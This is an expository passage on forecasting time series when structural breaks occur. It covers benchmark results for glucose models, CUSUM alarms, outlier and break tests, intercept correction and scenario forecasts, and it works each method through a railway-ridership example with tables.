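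*MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) measured the improvement on public datasets from people with type 1 diabetes. The table shows the RMSE of forecasts 30 minutes ahead, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), for three of the models tested. GluForecast is a network designed for this task, UniTS is a general pretrained network, and ridge regression is a linear model that shrinks its coefficients.

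| Model | Glucose only | With carbohydrates | With insulin | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GluForecast | 20.66 | 20.30 | 20.06 | 19.95 |
| UniTS | 21.10 | 20.81 | 20.65 | 20.44 |
| Ridge regression | 22.16 | 22.05 | 22.14 | 22.03 |

The best model improved by 3.4% and the linear one by 0.6%. Insulin data helped the two networks more than carbohydrate data did. Jeffries and colleagues suggest that this is partly because pumps record doses every five minutes, whereas people type in their meals a few times a day at most.

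*The Driver-Blindness Phenomenon* (Shakeri, 2025), a review of such studies, puts the typical gain from meal and insulin data at 5% to 10% for forecasts 30 minutes ahead and 10% to 20% for an hour ahead. Shakeri considers these gains alarmingly small, given how well physiologists understand the effects of meals and insulin, and blames both the data and the models. Meal times in diaries are often wrong by 15 to 30 minutes, and people misjudge carbohydrates by 20% to 40%. Glucose also changes slowly, so its recent path predicts the next half hour well, and a network can achieve a low error without learning much from the other inputs.

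The gains are larger in the hours after eating. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Time-Series Foundation Models and Multimodal Dietary Context for CGM Forecasting*, studied 44 people without type 1 diabetes, with 1,611 recorded meals. They kept a glucose-only forecast fixed and trained a second network to correct it using the nutrients in the latest meal and a photograph of it. They scaled the correction by a curve, learned from the data, that depends on the time since the meal. The curve peaked 40 to 60 minutes after eating and fell almost to zero by three and a half hours.

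For forecasts up to two hours ahead, the correction cut the overall RMSE by 3%, from 16.90 to 16.39, and the RMSE in the two hours after meals by 15%, from 28.79 to 24.51. The nutrient figures alone did slightly better after meals, at 24.17, so the photograph added nothing there. Having some record of the meal seems to matter more than how detailed it is. In *Interpretable Multihorizon Glucose Forecasting for Assessing Nutritional Information Impact*, adding fats and proteins to the carbohydrate count lowered the error by only 2% to 3% over the first two hours, in periods without exercise.

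### When the sensor fails or reaches its limit

A landslide can destroy the tilt sensor on the slope along with the track. If the software fills the missing readings with zeros, the model receives the same input as on a calm day and forecasts no effect. Jeffries and colleagues fill gaps in the carbohydrate record with zeros for up to 12 hours after a valid entry, so a lunch that someone ate but forgot to record is treated the same as no lunch.

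Drawing a straight line across the gap is safer for slow-moving quantities, but it requires the first reading after the gap, which a forecaster doesn't have until the sensor starts reporting again.

A saturated sensor is harder to notice because it keeps reporting its maximum. Suppose a railway loses 20,000 passengers a week for every metre of flood water, and the gauge stops at two metres. A three-metre flood reduces weekly ridership by 60,000, but the reading implies a loss of 40,000. Saturation also biases the coefficient. If the record contains one flood of two metres and one of three, the gauge shows two metres for both, and the regression estimates a loss of 25,000 passengers per metre. It then forecasts a loss of 50,000 for either flood, which is too high for the smaller one and too low for the larger one.

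One remedy is a second flag that equals 1 whenever the reading is missing or at its maximum. The model can then estimate a separate average effect for those periods, provided the sensor also failed in earlier events. Published accuracy figures mostly don't measure how models handle such failures, because researchers usually remove them. Zhang and colleagues split the record at every gap longer than two hours and drop the first two hours of each new stretch. Wang and colleagues treat zero values as noise and leave them out of their scores, although a closed road can also produce a zero.

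### A running total of forecast errors

Without a working sensor on the cause, a forecaster can still look for shocks in the forecast errors. The railway's fall from 100 to 60 produced an error of −40, or eight standard deviations, which is obvious without a statistical method. A smaller lasting change can go unnoticed in the noise for weeks. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) alarm detects it by adding up errors in the same direction.

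Let $z_t$ be the one-step forecast error divided by its normal standard deviation. To detect a fall, the forecaster updates

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} - z_t - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a threshold $H$. The allowance $k$ makes the total drain back to zero when the errors are ordinary noise. A common choice is $k = 0.5$, half the size of the average error that the forecaster wants to detect. A second total with the sign of $z_t$ reversed detects rises.

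Suppose a new bus route lowers the railway's normal level from 100 to 87.5 in week 3. The forecaster uses the AR(1) with $\phi = 0.6$ and a noise standard deviation of 5, and sets $H = 4$.

| Week | Passengers | Forecast | Error | $z_t$ | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101.5 | 100.0 | +1.5 | +0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 96.9 | 100.9 | −4.0 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 87.6 | 98.1 | −10.5 | −2.1 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 85.6 | 92.6 | −7.0 | −1.4 | 2.8 |
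| 5 | 89.9 | 91.4 | −1.5 | −0.3 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 83.9 | 93.9 | −10.0 | −2.0 | 4.1 |

The alarm comes in week 6, the fourth week of the new level, although no single error exceeded 2.1 standard deviations. The total was last zero in week 1, so the estimated start of the change is week 2, one week too early.

The errors shrink after the first week because each forecast starts from the latest value. A fall of 12.5 causes an average error of −12.5 in the first week and −5 in each later week. A random walk forecast adapts completely after one week, so the fall adds nothing more to the CUSUM.

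A lower threshold gives faster alarms and more false ones. The table assumes independent, normally distributed errors and an alarm for falls only.

| Threshold $H$ | Average weeks between false alarms | Average weeks to detect errors that average −1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6 |
| 4 | 335 | 8 |
| 5 | 930 | 10 |

One false alarm in six years is tolerable for one railway line, but a bank that runs the same weekly alarm on the debt of 42 governments would get a false alarm about every eight weeks.

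### Searching the record for outliers

An alarm does not identify the kind of change. Chen and Liu's 1993 procedure for outliers of unknown date estimates both the date and the type:

1. Fit an ARIMA model as if there were no outliers, and calculate its errors.
2. For every date and each of the four outlier types, estimate the size of an outlier and divide it by its standard error.
3. If the largest ratio exceeds a critical value, usually between 3 and 4, subtract that outlier's effect and search again.
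4. When no large ratio remains, re-estimate the model and all the outliers together, drop any that are no longer significant, and repeat the search with the new coefficients.

The critical value is high because the search makes many comparisons. A record of 200 weeks has 800 combinations of date and type. About 40 would pass the usual cutoff of 1.96 by chance, but fewer than one would pass a cutoff of 3.5.

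Each type of shock produces a different pattern of forecast errors. In the railway's AR(1) model, an additive outlier of size 1 changes one error by 1 and the next by −0.6. A level shift of the same size changes the first error by 1 and each later error by 0.4. For the fall from 100 to 60, the ratios are as follows.

| Type | First week | Second week, if traffic returns to 100 | Second week, if traffic stays at 60 |
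|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | −8.0 | −9.3 | −5.2 |
| Level shift | −8.0 | −5.6 | −8.6 |
| Temporary change | −8.0 | −7.5 | −8.3 |
| Innovational outlier | −8.0 | −8.0 | −8.0 |

The four types tie in the first week, as Chen and Liu proved they must. If traffic stays at 60, the level shift leads the temporary change by only 0.3 in the second week, and ordinary noise could easily reverse that lead.

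### Tests for several breaks

The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method for regressions whose coefficients change at several unknown dates. In the simplest case, the series has a constant mean between breaks. The method chooses the break dates that minimise the sum of squared errors across the whole series. For the values 101, 99, 100, 60, 61 and 59, a single mean gives a sum of 2,404. A break after the second value reduces it to 1,204, and a break after the third reduces it to 4.

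Trying every combination of break dates quickly becomes impractical. With 200 observations, there are about 1.3 million ways to place three breaks. But there are only 20,100 possible stretches of consecutive observations, as Casini and Perron (2018) explain in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*. The software calculates the sum for each stretch once, then finds the best combination.

Splitting a series always reduces the sum of squared errors, so the forecaster must also test whether a break is real. The standard test for one break calculates a statistic at every candidate date and uses the largest. This search raises the 5% critical value for a change in one coefficient from 3.84, the value for a date known in advance, to about 8.6. To find several breaks, the forecaster splits the series at the first one and tests each part again until no part has a significant break.

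Testing for one additional break at a time can stop too early. If a ten-week strike cuts traffic and traffic then recovers, the second break reverses the first, so a single break at either date explains little. Bai and Perron therefore also provide a test of no breaks against any number up to a chosen maximum.

The main drawback for a forecaster is that every stretch must have a minimum length. Casini and Perron do not consider this restrictive, since the minimum can be small, but they are studying a finished sample in retrospect. With a minimum of 15% of 200 weeks, the method cannot place a break in the last 30 weeks, so it would miss the effect of a rival line that opened last month.

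### An indicator for every date

Indicator saturation doesn't require a shock to last a minimum length of time. It gives every date its own indicator and keeps the significant ones. Impulse-indicator saturation uses pulses to find outliers, while step-indicator saturation uses steps to find level shifts.

A regression cannot estimate 200 indicators from 200 observations at once, so the software adds them in blocks. In the simplest version, the forecaster adds indicators for the first 100 weeks, records the significant ones, and does the same for the last 100 weeks. The forecaster then tests all the recorded indicators together. A strict significance level keeps chance findings rare. At the 0.1% level, an average of 0.2 out of 200 irrelevant indicators would stay in the model.

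A model that fits the past well can still forecast badly. *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2024) applied impulse and step indicator saturation to an AR(1) for monthly UK GDP, using data up to December 2020. The search selected three impulses and four steps, all dated 2020, and the resulting model tracked the lockdown collapse closely. Its forecasts for January 2021 to June 2022 were far worse than those of the plain AR(1), which had fitted 2020 very badly.

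Overfitting or bad luck may explain part of this. Castle and colleagues investigated another cause, a change in the autoregressive coefficient $\phi$. If the railway's $\phi$ fell from 0.6 to 0.4 and its constant stayed at 40, the mean would fall from 100 to 66.7. A step indicator can lower the level, but the model still uses a single $\phi$ for both periods. To address this, they multiply each selected step by the previous value of the series, add these products to the model and run the selection again. This can greatly improve forecasts after such a shift.

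### A trend that has just changed

If the railway instead loses another 10,000 passengers each week, the AR(1) keeps predicting a return towards 100,000, and its errors, in thousands, are −10, −14 and −18. A one-off drop to 60,000 would give errors of −40 and +24, and a lasting drop to 60,000 would give −40, −16 and −16. Of the three, only the change in trend produces errors that keep the same sign and grow in size.

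Castle, Doornik and Hendry, in *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, turn this pattern into a real-time rule. When successive one-step errors have the same sign and increase in size, the forecaster adds an impulse indicator for each of those periods. The indicators absorb the errors and serve as intercept corrections, which shift the next forecast by the recent error. The forecaster then replaces the indicators with a smooth path, such as a straight line or a curve, and tests whether it captures what the indicators did.

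In the railway example, traffic is at 70 after three weeks, so the uncorrected forecast for the fourth week is $40 + 0.6 \times 70 = 82$. Adding the last error, −18, gives 64. The three weekly errors so far are −10, −14 and −18, and extending them in a straight line gives a next error of −22. Adding that instead gives a forecast of 60, which is correct if the decline continues at the same rate.

Noise can produce the same pattern. Three independent errors have the same sign a quarter of the time and grow in size a sixth of the time, so noise passes the rule's first check about one time in 24. The size of the errors therefore matters as well as their order, and in the example they are 2, 2.8 and 3.6 standard deviations.

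Castle and colleagues' simulations indicate that the rule can work after two or three periods. Their example is UK money demand, whose trend changed sharply after the Finance Act of 1984. Those data are quarterly, so two or three periods mean six to nine months of the new trend, whereas the Act was public from the start.

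## Why forecasts fail after a structural break, and how history-only models recover

Many models leave out most of what affects a series, forecast it reliably for years and then fail for months. Since the 1990s, the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry have argued that location shifts cause most of these failures. They define forecast failure as errors significantly larger than the model's past fit would suggest, so a model that was always imprecise has not failed. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) sets out the argument in two short derivations.

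### Leaving out a variable

Suppose weekly railway traffic depends on the previous week's petrol price $z_{t-1}$:

$$y_t = \theta + \beta\,(z_{t-1} - \kappa) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\kappa$ is the average petrol price and $\theta$ is average traffic. A forecaster who has never thought about petrol forecasts $\theta$ every week and makes the error

$$y_t - \theta = \beta\,(z_{t-1} - \kappa) + \varepsilon_t$$

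Both terms average zero as long as the average petrol price stays at $\kappa$, so the forecast is unbiased. The errors are larger than they need to be. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 thousand passengers and petrol prices move traffic with a standard deviation of 3 thousand, the errors have a standard deviation of 5 thousand. But the errors on past data were just as large, so the forecaster's intervals have the right width.

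Leaving out a variable can even improve forecasts, because estimating a coefficient close to zero may add more error than omitting the variable. Castle and colleagues mention two exceptions. Omitting the constant biases the forecasts of any series whose mean is not zero. If the errors are correlated over time, the usual formulas can understate the noise, so a test may indicate a forecast failure when there was none.

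### A shift in the mean

Now suppose the forecaster knows the correct equation, including the exact value of $\beta$. A rival line opens and average traffic moves from $\theta$ to $\theta^*$. The error becomes

$$y_t - \hat{y}_t = (\theta^* - \theta) + \varepsilon_t$$

On average, the forecast misses by the size of the shift in every period until the forecaster changes $\theta$. Knowing the petrol price and its exact effect does not reduce this bias.

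A change in $\beta$ does less damage because the error, $(\beta^* - \beta)(z_{t-1} - \kappa) + \varepsilon_t$, still averages zero. Clements and Hendry (2010) point out in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* that such changes are hard to detect and may barely affect forecast accuracy, although they can mislead a policymaker who relies on the old coefficient.

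Castle and colleagues extend the result to a change in $\kappa$, but the extension holds only if the forecaster also updates $\kappa$ in the model. Otherwise, a permanent rise in the petrol price changes the forecasts even if average traffic has stayed at $\theta$.

A lasting rise in the petrol price would usually change passenger traffic too, so omitting a variable is safe only while its average is stable. If each penny on the price adds 200 passengers a week and the price rises permanently by 40 pence, traffic settles 8,000 higher. A forecast that ignores the petrol price is then 8,000 too low every week.

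### Why forecasts return to the old level

The AR(1) model used for the railway has a constant mean $\mu$, and its equation can take a form that shows what the model does with it:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = -(1-\phi)\,(y_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t$$

With $\phi = 0.6$, the model predicts that traffic will close 40% of its gap from the mean each week. Suppose the mean falls from 100 to 60. Traffic now closes 40% of its gap from 60, but the model still uses 100. Actual traffic minus the forecast is therefore $0.4 \times (60 - 100) = -16$, however far traffic has already moved. The table leaves out the noise.

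| Week after the shift | Passengers | Forecast made the week before | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0 | 100.0 | −16 |
| 2 | 74.4 | 90.4 | −16 |
| 3 | 68.6 | 84.6 | −16 |
| 4 | 65.2 | 81.2 | −16 |
| Eventually | 60.0 | 76.0 | −16 |

Traffic falls every week, and the model keeps forecasting a recovery. This happens because new observations change the starting point of the forecast but not the mean it returns to.

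Economists call this an equilibrium-correction model, and the class includes most regressions and vector autoregressions, which predict several series from each other's past values. It also includes models of cointegrated series, where the "equilibrium" is a stable relationship, such as the one between income and spending. For a model of growth with average rate $\gamma$ and feedback $\alpha$,

$$\Delta y_t = \gamma + \alpha\,(\text{gap}_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t,$$

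the average error after a shift is $(\gamma^* - \gamma) - \alpha(\mu^* - \mu)$. Clements and Hendry explain why the second term can be so large. The equilibrium concerns levels, while the forecast concerns growth, which is a much smaller number. With a feedback of −0.2, a 10% shift in the equilibrium biases the growth forecast by 2 percentage points, which is as much as many economies grow in a year.

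### Adding the last error back

The simplest repair is intercept correction, which adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. Macroeconomic forecasters have long done this by hand and call the adjustments "add factors". In the second week after the shift, the railway forecast of 90.4 becomes $90.4 - 16 = 74.4$, which is correct.

The price is extra noise. Suppose a shift adds $d$ to every one-step error, and the forecaster adds a share $g$ of the last error to the next forecast. The new error is $(1-g)d + \varepsilon_t - g\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$, and its expected square is

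$$(1-g)^2 d^2 + (1+g^2)\,\sigma^2$$

The table gives the resulting RMSE for noise with $\sigma = 5$.

| Share of last error added | No shift | Shift adds 5 to each error | Shift adds 16 to each error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 7.1 | 16.8 |
| Half | 5.6 | 6.1 | 9.8 |
| All | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Full correction doubles the error variance in calm times and is more accurate than no correction only when $d$ is larger than $\sigma$. Half correction adds much less variance in calm times and still removes much of the bias after a break.

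Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, recommend adding about half of the last known error to an average of several forecasts, as a starting point. In a well-known 1969 example, averaging two forecasts of monthly air travel in 1953 lowered the mean squared error from 188 for the better forecast to 150. Liu and Vasnev lowered it to 103 by adding half of the previous month's error. The example covers only twelve months, but the correction also often improved the average forecast in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The gains largely disappeared four quarters ahead, when the last known error was already out of date.

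Intercept correction makes forecasts worse after a one-off event. Following the landslide, the AR(1) model forecast 76 and traffic returned to 100. Adding the error of −40 would have lowered that forecast to 36. The next error is +24, so the corrected forecast for the week after would be 124. The forecaster has to decide whether the shift is lasting, but cannot tell from the data available at the forecast origin. Castle and colleagues add that an error in the latest published figure looks the same as a break, and the two require corrections in opposite directions.

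### Differencing the fitted model

A forecaster can also remove the mean from the model altogether. Subtracting last week's equation from this week's cancels the constant, which leaves the forecast

$$\hat{y}_{n+1} = y_n + \phi\,(y_n - y_{n-1})$$

For the third week after the shift, this gives $74.4 + 0.6 \times (74.4 - 84) = 68.6$, again correct. The forecaster estimates $\phi$ in the usual way and differences the model only when forecasting. The result is algebraically the same as adding the whole of the last error to the forecast, so it has the same drawback. Averaging over the last few changes and levels reduces the noise but slows the adjustment. Averaging over the whole record gives nearly the original model, with its old mean.

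Clements and Hendry also examine a cruder rule, which forecasts that the latest change in the series will repeat. The rule can do well after a shift because the latest change already reflects the new mean and the effects of any variables the forecaster left out. However, the rule does not anticipate shifts, so if one comes after the forecast is made, the rule misses by as much as the other models do.

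### Choosing how much history to use

Another repair is to estimate the model only from recent data. Suppose traffic has been at its new level for four weeks, with independent noise of standard deviation 5. The average of those four weeks estimates the new level with an RMSE of 2.5. If the shift was only 3, including two weeks from before it lowers the RMSE to 2.3, because the reduction in random error outweighs the added bias. If the shift was 40, including even one earlier week raises the RMSE to 8.3.

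The best window is harder to find for a model with several coefficients. Nocciola (2019), in *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems*, simulated two linked series whose relationship changed. In one case, with ten observations after the break, adding five from before it gave the worst forecasts. Adding 20 gave better forecasts than adding none, and adding 100 gave the best. With 100 observations after the break, the best window included only three earlier ones. Shortening the window can therefore increase forecast error even though it reduces bias. Forecasters who are unsure which window to use can average forecasts from windows of different lengths.

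Exponential smoothing gives older observations progressively less weight. With a weight of 0.3 on the newest value, the railway's smoothed level was still 13.7 too high after three weeks at 60. With a weight of 0.7, it would have been only 1.1 too high. In calm periods, when the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 5, the one-step RMSE is 5.4 with a weight of 0.3 and 6.2 with a weight of 0.7, compared with 5.0 for a forecaster who knows the true mean.

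Pooling, or averaging the forecasts of different models, works after a shift if the models' errors partly cancel. In the railway's second week, the AR(1) is 16 too high and the random walk is 9.6 too high, so the errors don't cancel and the average is 12.8 too high. Pooling avoids relying on the worst model alone, but that model's errors still enter the average.

### UK growth and unemployment after 2008

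Castle and colleagues tested these repairs on the 2008 recession. They estimated models of annual UK GDP growth on data from 1958 to 2007 and forecast one quarter ahead from early 2008 to mid-2011. For annual unemployment, they estimated models on data from 1865 to 2008 and forecast one year ahead from 2009 to 2014. The table gives the average error (actual minus forecast) and the RMSE, in percentage points.

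| Method | GDP growth: average error | GDP growth: RMSE | Unemployment: average error | Unemployment: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | −1.13 | 1.65 | – | – |
| Autoregression plus last error | −0.10 | 0.98 | – | – |
| Vector autoregression (VAR) | −1.21 | 2.04 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| VAR with indicators for past shifts | −1.95 | 2.62 | −0.09 | 0.79 |
| Differenced VAR | −0.02 | 1.14 | −0.24 | 1.10 |
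| Random walk | −0.11 | 1.61 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Average of all methods | −0.44 | 1.16 | −0.16 | 1.00 |

For GDP growth, the unrepaired models' forecasts were more than a percentage point too high on average. Adding the last error to the autoregression cut its RMSE by 40%, and differencing the VAR cut its RMSE by 44%. The repaired models also beat the random walk, so the coefficients estimated before the recession were still useful once the old mean was removed.

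For unemployment, the repairs made the forecasts worse. Because it fit the past well, the VAR with indicators for past shifts gave the best forecasts of unemployment, which did not shift, and the worst forecasts of growth, which did.

The two tests contain only 14 and 6 forecasts, all from a single recession. The growth test also used figures published in July 2011, whereas a forecaster in 2008 had only early estimates. But the pattern matched other periods. In 1944–1949, when unemployment did shift, the random walk and the rule that repeats the latest change were preferred.

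Unemployment was surprisingly easy to forecast. GDP fell by about 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. In 1991–1992, a 2% fall had raised it from 7% to 10%. The VAR used the long-term interest rate minus both inflation and real growth, and past unemployment had risen when that difference was high. In 2008 growth collapsed, but the Bank of England also pushed interest rates down, so the two shifts largely cancelled. A model that used GDP growth alone as its outside variable predicted a large rise in unemployment that never came, because growth had shifted without a matching shift in unemployment.

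### How the age of a break matters

Real recessions don't show how a method would have done without the shift. Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026), in *SynForecast*, made that comparison with artificial data. They work at Nixtla, a forecasting software company, and SynForecast is also the name of its program for generating series. They created 300 monthly series of 144 observations, then made a copy of each that was identical until one lasting level shift of three times the typical standard deviation. They repeated the test with five sets of series.

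Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both copies, without any information about the shift. The seasonal naïve method repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. AutoETS automatically chooses among versions of exponential smoothing. NHITS is a neural network that received only the last 18 observations in this test. Without a shift, their MASE was 1.01, 0.81 and 0.72. The table shows how much the shift added to each.

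| Start of the shift | Seasonal naïve | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 months before the forecast origin | 0.00 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| 36 months before | 0.00 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| 18 months before | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.33 |
| 6 months before | +1.14 | +0.15 | +1.39 |
| 1 month before | +1.62 | +1.44 | +1.90 |
| 6 months after | +1.14 | +1.28 | +1.33 |

How much a past shift hurts a forecast depends on which part of the history the method uses. The seasonal naïve forecast copies the last 12 months, so a shift that began six months ago makes about half of the forecast wrong, and one that began at least 12 months ago has no effect. NHITS forecast badly when the shift fell inside its 18-month window, but shifts well before the window had almost no effect. AutoETS uses the whole history, and even a six-year-old shift raised its error a little, probably because the jump leads it to choose a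 level that adjusts faster.

The shift also changes which method is best. NHITS had the lowest error without a shift, but six months after a shift, its total MASE was about 2.1, compared with 0.96 for AutoETS. One month after the shift, none of the methods had recovered.

The test used one size of shift, one type of artificial series and a small network, so the numbers do not carry over to other data. It also did not include any model that was given information about the event.

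### What it takes to forecast a break

History-only repairs start working only after the shift has reached the data. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, list six conditions for forecasting a break before it happens:

1. The break is predictable, meaning that it has causes that come before it.
2. Information about those causes exists.
3. The forecaster has that information at the forecast origin.
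4. The forecasting model includes it.
5. The forecaster has a workable method for selecting the model.
6. The forecasts are accurate enough to be useful, and so are the estimates of their uncertainty.

The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami did not meet the third condition. Nobody could have predicted the earthquake that caused it, but after the earthquake, sensors could have been used to warn more distant coasts. Such sensors were not yet in place in the Indian Ocean, as they were in the Pacific. Some causes of the 2007–2009 financial crisis were visible beforehand, such as risky mortgages and high borrowing, but others came to light only later, including large loans that banks kept off their balance sheets.

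The published opening date of the railway's rival line satisfies the first three conditions. A model that uses only past passenger numbers fails the fourth. Adding a flag for the opening satisfies the fourth but leaves the fifth and sixth in doubt, because the railway has had no earlier rival from which to estimate the effect.

Castle and colleagues also divide the forecaster's information into two sets. Normal forces, such as fares, incomes and petrol prices, move a series from period to period. Break drivers, such as new laws, wars, inventions and natural disasters, change how the series responds to the normal forces or the level around which it moves. In their example, again UK money demand, the normal forces are incomes, prices and interest rates. After the 1984 change in the law led banks to pay interest on current accounts, people held different amounts of money at the same incomes,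 prices and market interest rates, so a model with excellent data on the normal forces would still have failed.

The distinction determines what an outside variable can do for a forecast. Suppose

$$y_t = c + \beta z_t + s_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $z_t$ is the variable in the model and $s_t$ is the effect of a break driver that the model leaves out. If the average of $z_t$ shifts, the forecast shifts with it and remains unbiased. If $s_t$ goes from 0 to −40, the average error is −40 for any value of $\beta$. A petrol price in the railway model protects the forecast from a lasting change in petrol prices but not from a rival line. Adding an outside variable protects the forecast only if that variable itself carries the shift. The forecaster also has to know the variable's new value in time, by observing it before the series responds or by forecasting it.

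Even then, the model needs the right coefficient, which may be impossible to estimate from past data. Castle and colleagues simulated a series that was unrelated to a second variable for 94 periods and then depended on it with a coefficient of 1. The variable averaged 4, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. After the break, forecasts from the unchanged model were about 4 too low in every period. Including the variable and estimating its coefficient from the whole record hardly helped, because the 94 earlier periods kept the estimate close to zero. Estimating it from only the periods after the break gave a value close to 1, but this was not possible until those periods had been observed.

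Intercept correction, which used no outside variable, had an average error close to zero from the second period onwards. Its typical absolute error was about 1.5, compared with 4.1 for the unchanged model. When the researchers reduced the variable's average to 0.8, less than the noise, intercept correction did worse than the unchanged model.

If similar breaks have happened before, a model can learn the conditions that trigger them. In another simulation, the fitted model allowed the series to jump after its last value crossed a threshold. When a jump was due in the next period, this model forecast considerably better than an AR(1) or a random walk for moderate breaks, but not for large or frequent ones.

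In the last simulation, the series moved towards a new level along a smooth curve. The forecaster knew the curve's starting date and form, which is more than forecasters usually know in practice, but not how far or how fast the series would move. One step ahead, estimating the correct curve gave exactly the same expected squared error as intercept correction or differencing. The three methods performed similarly for up to four periods, and all did far better than ignoring the break. Knowing when the break began and what form it took helped little without an estimate of its size.

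## Forecasting when the future input or the size of the shock is unknown

To use an outside variable, a forecaster needs to know its future value and its effect on the series, but often knows only one of them. The railway may have enough years of records to estimate how many extra passengers a warm week brings to the coast line, but it doesn't yet know next week's temperature. When the rival line's opening date is announced, the railway knows when the shock will come but has no past data on how many passengers a rival takes.

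### Forecasting the input first

Suppose weekly traffic, in thousands, depends on the week's average temperature $x$:

$$y = 100 + \beta\,(x - \bar{x}) + \varepsilon$$

Each extra degree brings 2,000 passengers, so $\beta = 2$. The noise has a variance of $\sigma^2 = 9$, and temperature varies around its average $\bar{x}$ with a variance of 4. The forecaster has to put a temperature forecast $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, which makes the error $\beta(x - \hat{x}) + \varepsilon$. If the temperature error is unrelated to the noise, the variances add:

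$$\text{Var}(y - \hat{y}) = \sigma^2 + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(x - \hat{x})$$

| Temperature used in the forecast | Variance of the temperature error | Variance of the traffic error |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 9 |
| Good forecast | 1 | 13 |
| Long-run average, which amounts to leaving temperature out | 4 | 25 |
| Poor forecast | 6 | 33 |

With the poor forecast, the model does worse than one without temperature, even though its equation and coefficient are exactly right. The two models do equally well when the variance of the input's forecast error equals the variance of the input itself, which is 4 here. The economist Richard Ashley proposed this comparison in 1983 to decide whether a macroeconomic forecast is good enough to use as an input. *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (2011) adds three formal tests of his criterion. These are useful because the ratio of the two variances,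 when calculated from a few dozen past forecasts, can easily fall on the wrong side of 1 by chance.

A poor input forecast can still be useful if the forecaster gives it less weight. Suppose its errors are noise unrelated to the true temperature. The best estimate of the temperature's departure from average is then $4/(4+6) = 0.4$ of the forecast departure, and the variance of the traffic error falls from 33 to 18.6. Estimating the model on past temperature *forecasts* instead of past temperatures gives the same result, because the estimated coefficient is then 0.8 instead of 2. This requires an archive of the forecasts as the weather service issued them.

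The forecast interval also has to include the extra variance. An interval that allows only for the noise extends 5.9 on each side of the forecast and should contain the outcome 95% of the time. It actually contains the outcome about 90% of the time with the good temperature forecast and about 69% with the poor one.

One way to include uncertainty about the input is to simulate many possible paths for it, forecast the target along each, and pool the results. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* does this with 100 simulated paths, taking their step-to-step correlation from the input's history. If the input is temperature, for example, independent daily draws would understate the uncertainty in a weekly total, because a warm Monday makes a warm Tuesday more likely.

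### Testing with the true input or with what was known

The same model can have an error variance of 9 or 33 depending on whether the test gives it the input's realised values (ex-post) or only what was available at the forecast origin (ex-ante). The two tests are identical for inputs such as public holidays, as the textbook section *Forecasting with regression* points out.

An ex-post test is a fair check of whether the model has the right relationship between temperature and traffic, but it does not measure the accuracy a user will get. In the railway example, the temperature model would have the lower error in an ex-post comparison, 9 against 25, but the higher error, 33 against 25, for a manager who had only the poor forecast.

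Published tests on energy data differ in whether their inputs would have been available when the forecast was made. *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) predicts the load on 200 local electricity feeders four days ahead. It uses weather forecasts made one to three hours in advance, which nobody would have had four days earlier, so the paper labels its load forecasts ex post.

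*Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) forecasts heat demand on two German district heating networks. Its main comparison assumes a perfect temperature forecast, and a separate analysis uses archived weather predictions. Most of the demand forecasts reach only 24 hours ahead, where temperature forecasts are usually good, so the assumption is closer to reality than it would be over four days.

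Testing a model with the recorded future values of an input can mislead if the record is wrong. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) gave seven models the recorded weather for the days they were forecasting, and all seven did worse than without it, even though air conditioning use in a hot city should follow the temperature. A quality check flagged the weather record for May 2024 to June 2025, almost the whole test period, and the paper concludes that the recorded weather is probably wrong. Only 38 forecasts per model, one for each house, fell on a date that passed the check, against 12,730 on suspect dates. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the value of weather data.

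Later revisions to economic statistics can also leak into a test, so the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends reconstructing the data as they stood at the time of each decision.

### Scenario forecasts

In a scenario forecast, the forecaster assumes a future path for the input instead of predicting it, and forecasts the series under that assumption. In the railway model, the forecast is 104,000 passengers for a week two degrees warmer than average and 96,000 for a week two degrees cooler. The central banks of the United Kingdom and Brazil publish forecasts under different assumptions about interest rates.

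An interval around a scenario forecast covers only the uncertainty that remains if the scenario's assumption holds. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting* notes that each scenario may be unlikely, so the "best" and "worst" cases are not the ends of a 95% interval.

The coefficient also has to describe what happens when somebody *changes* the input. The lockdown regression, for example, could forecast case counts but would mislead a minister who used it to compare scenarios with and without a lockdown.

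Many scenarios involve input values outside the series' history, such as a doubling of fares. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models handle them. It uses 100 series from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, with added effects of outside variables whose exact size is known. In each of the 37,665 tasks, a model receives a history of events and forecasts the target during one more. That event either repeats the input values of an earlier one or moves the inputs beyond the range in the history. The table gives each model's skill relative to a forecast that repeats the last value.

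| Model | Repeated values | Values beyond the range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (language model) | 84.8% | 50.3% |
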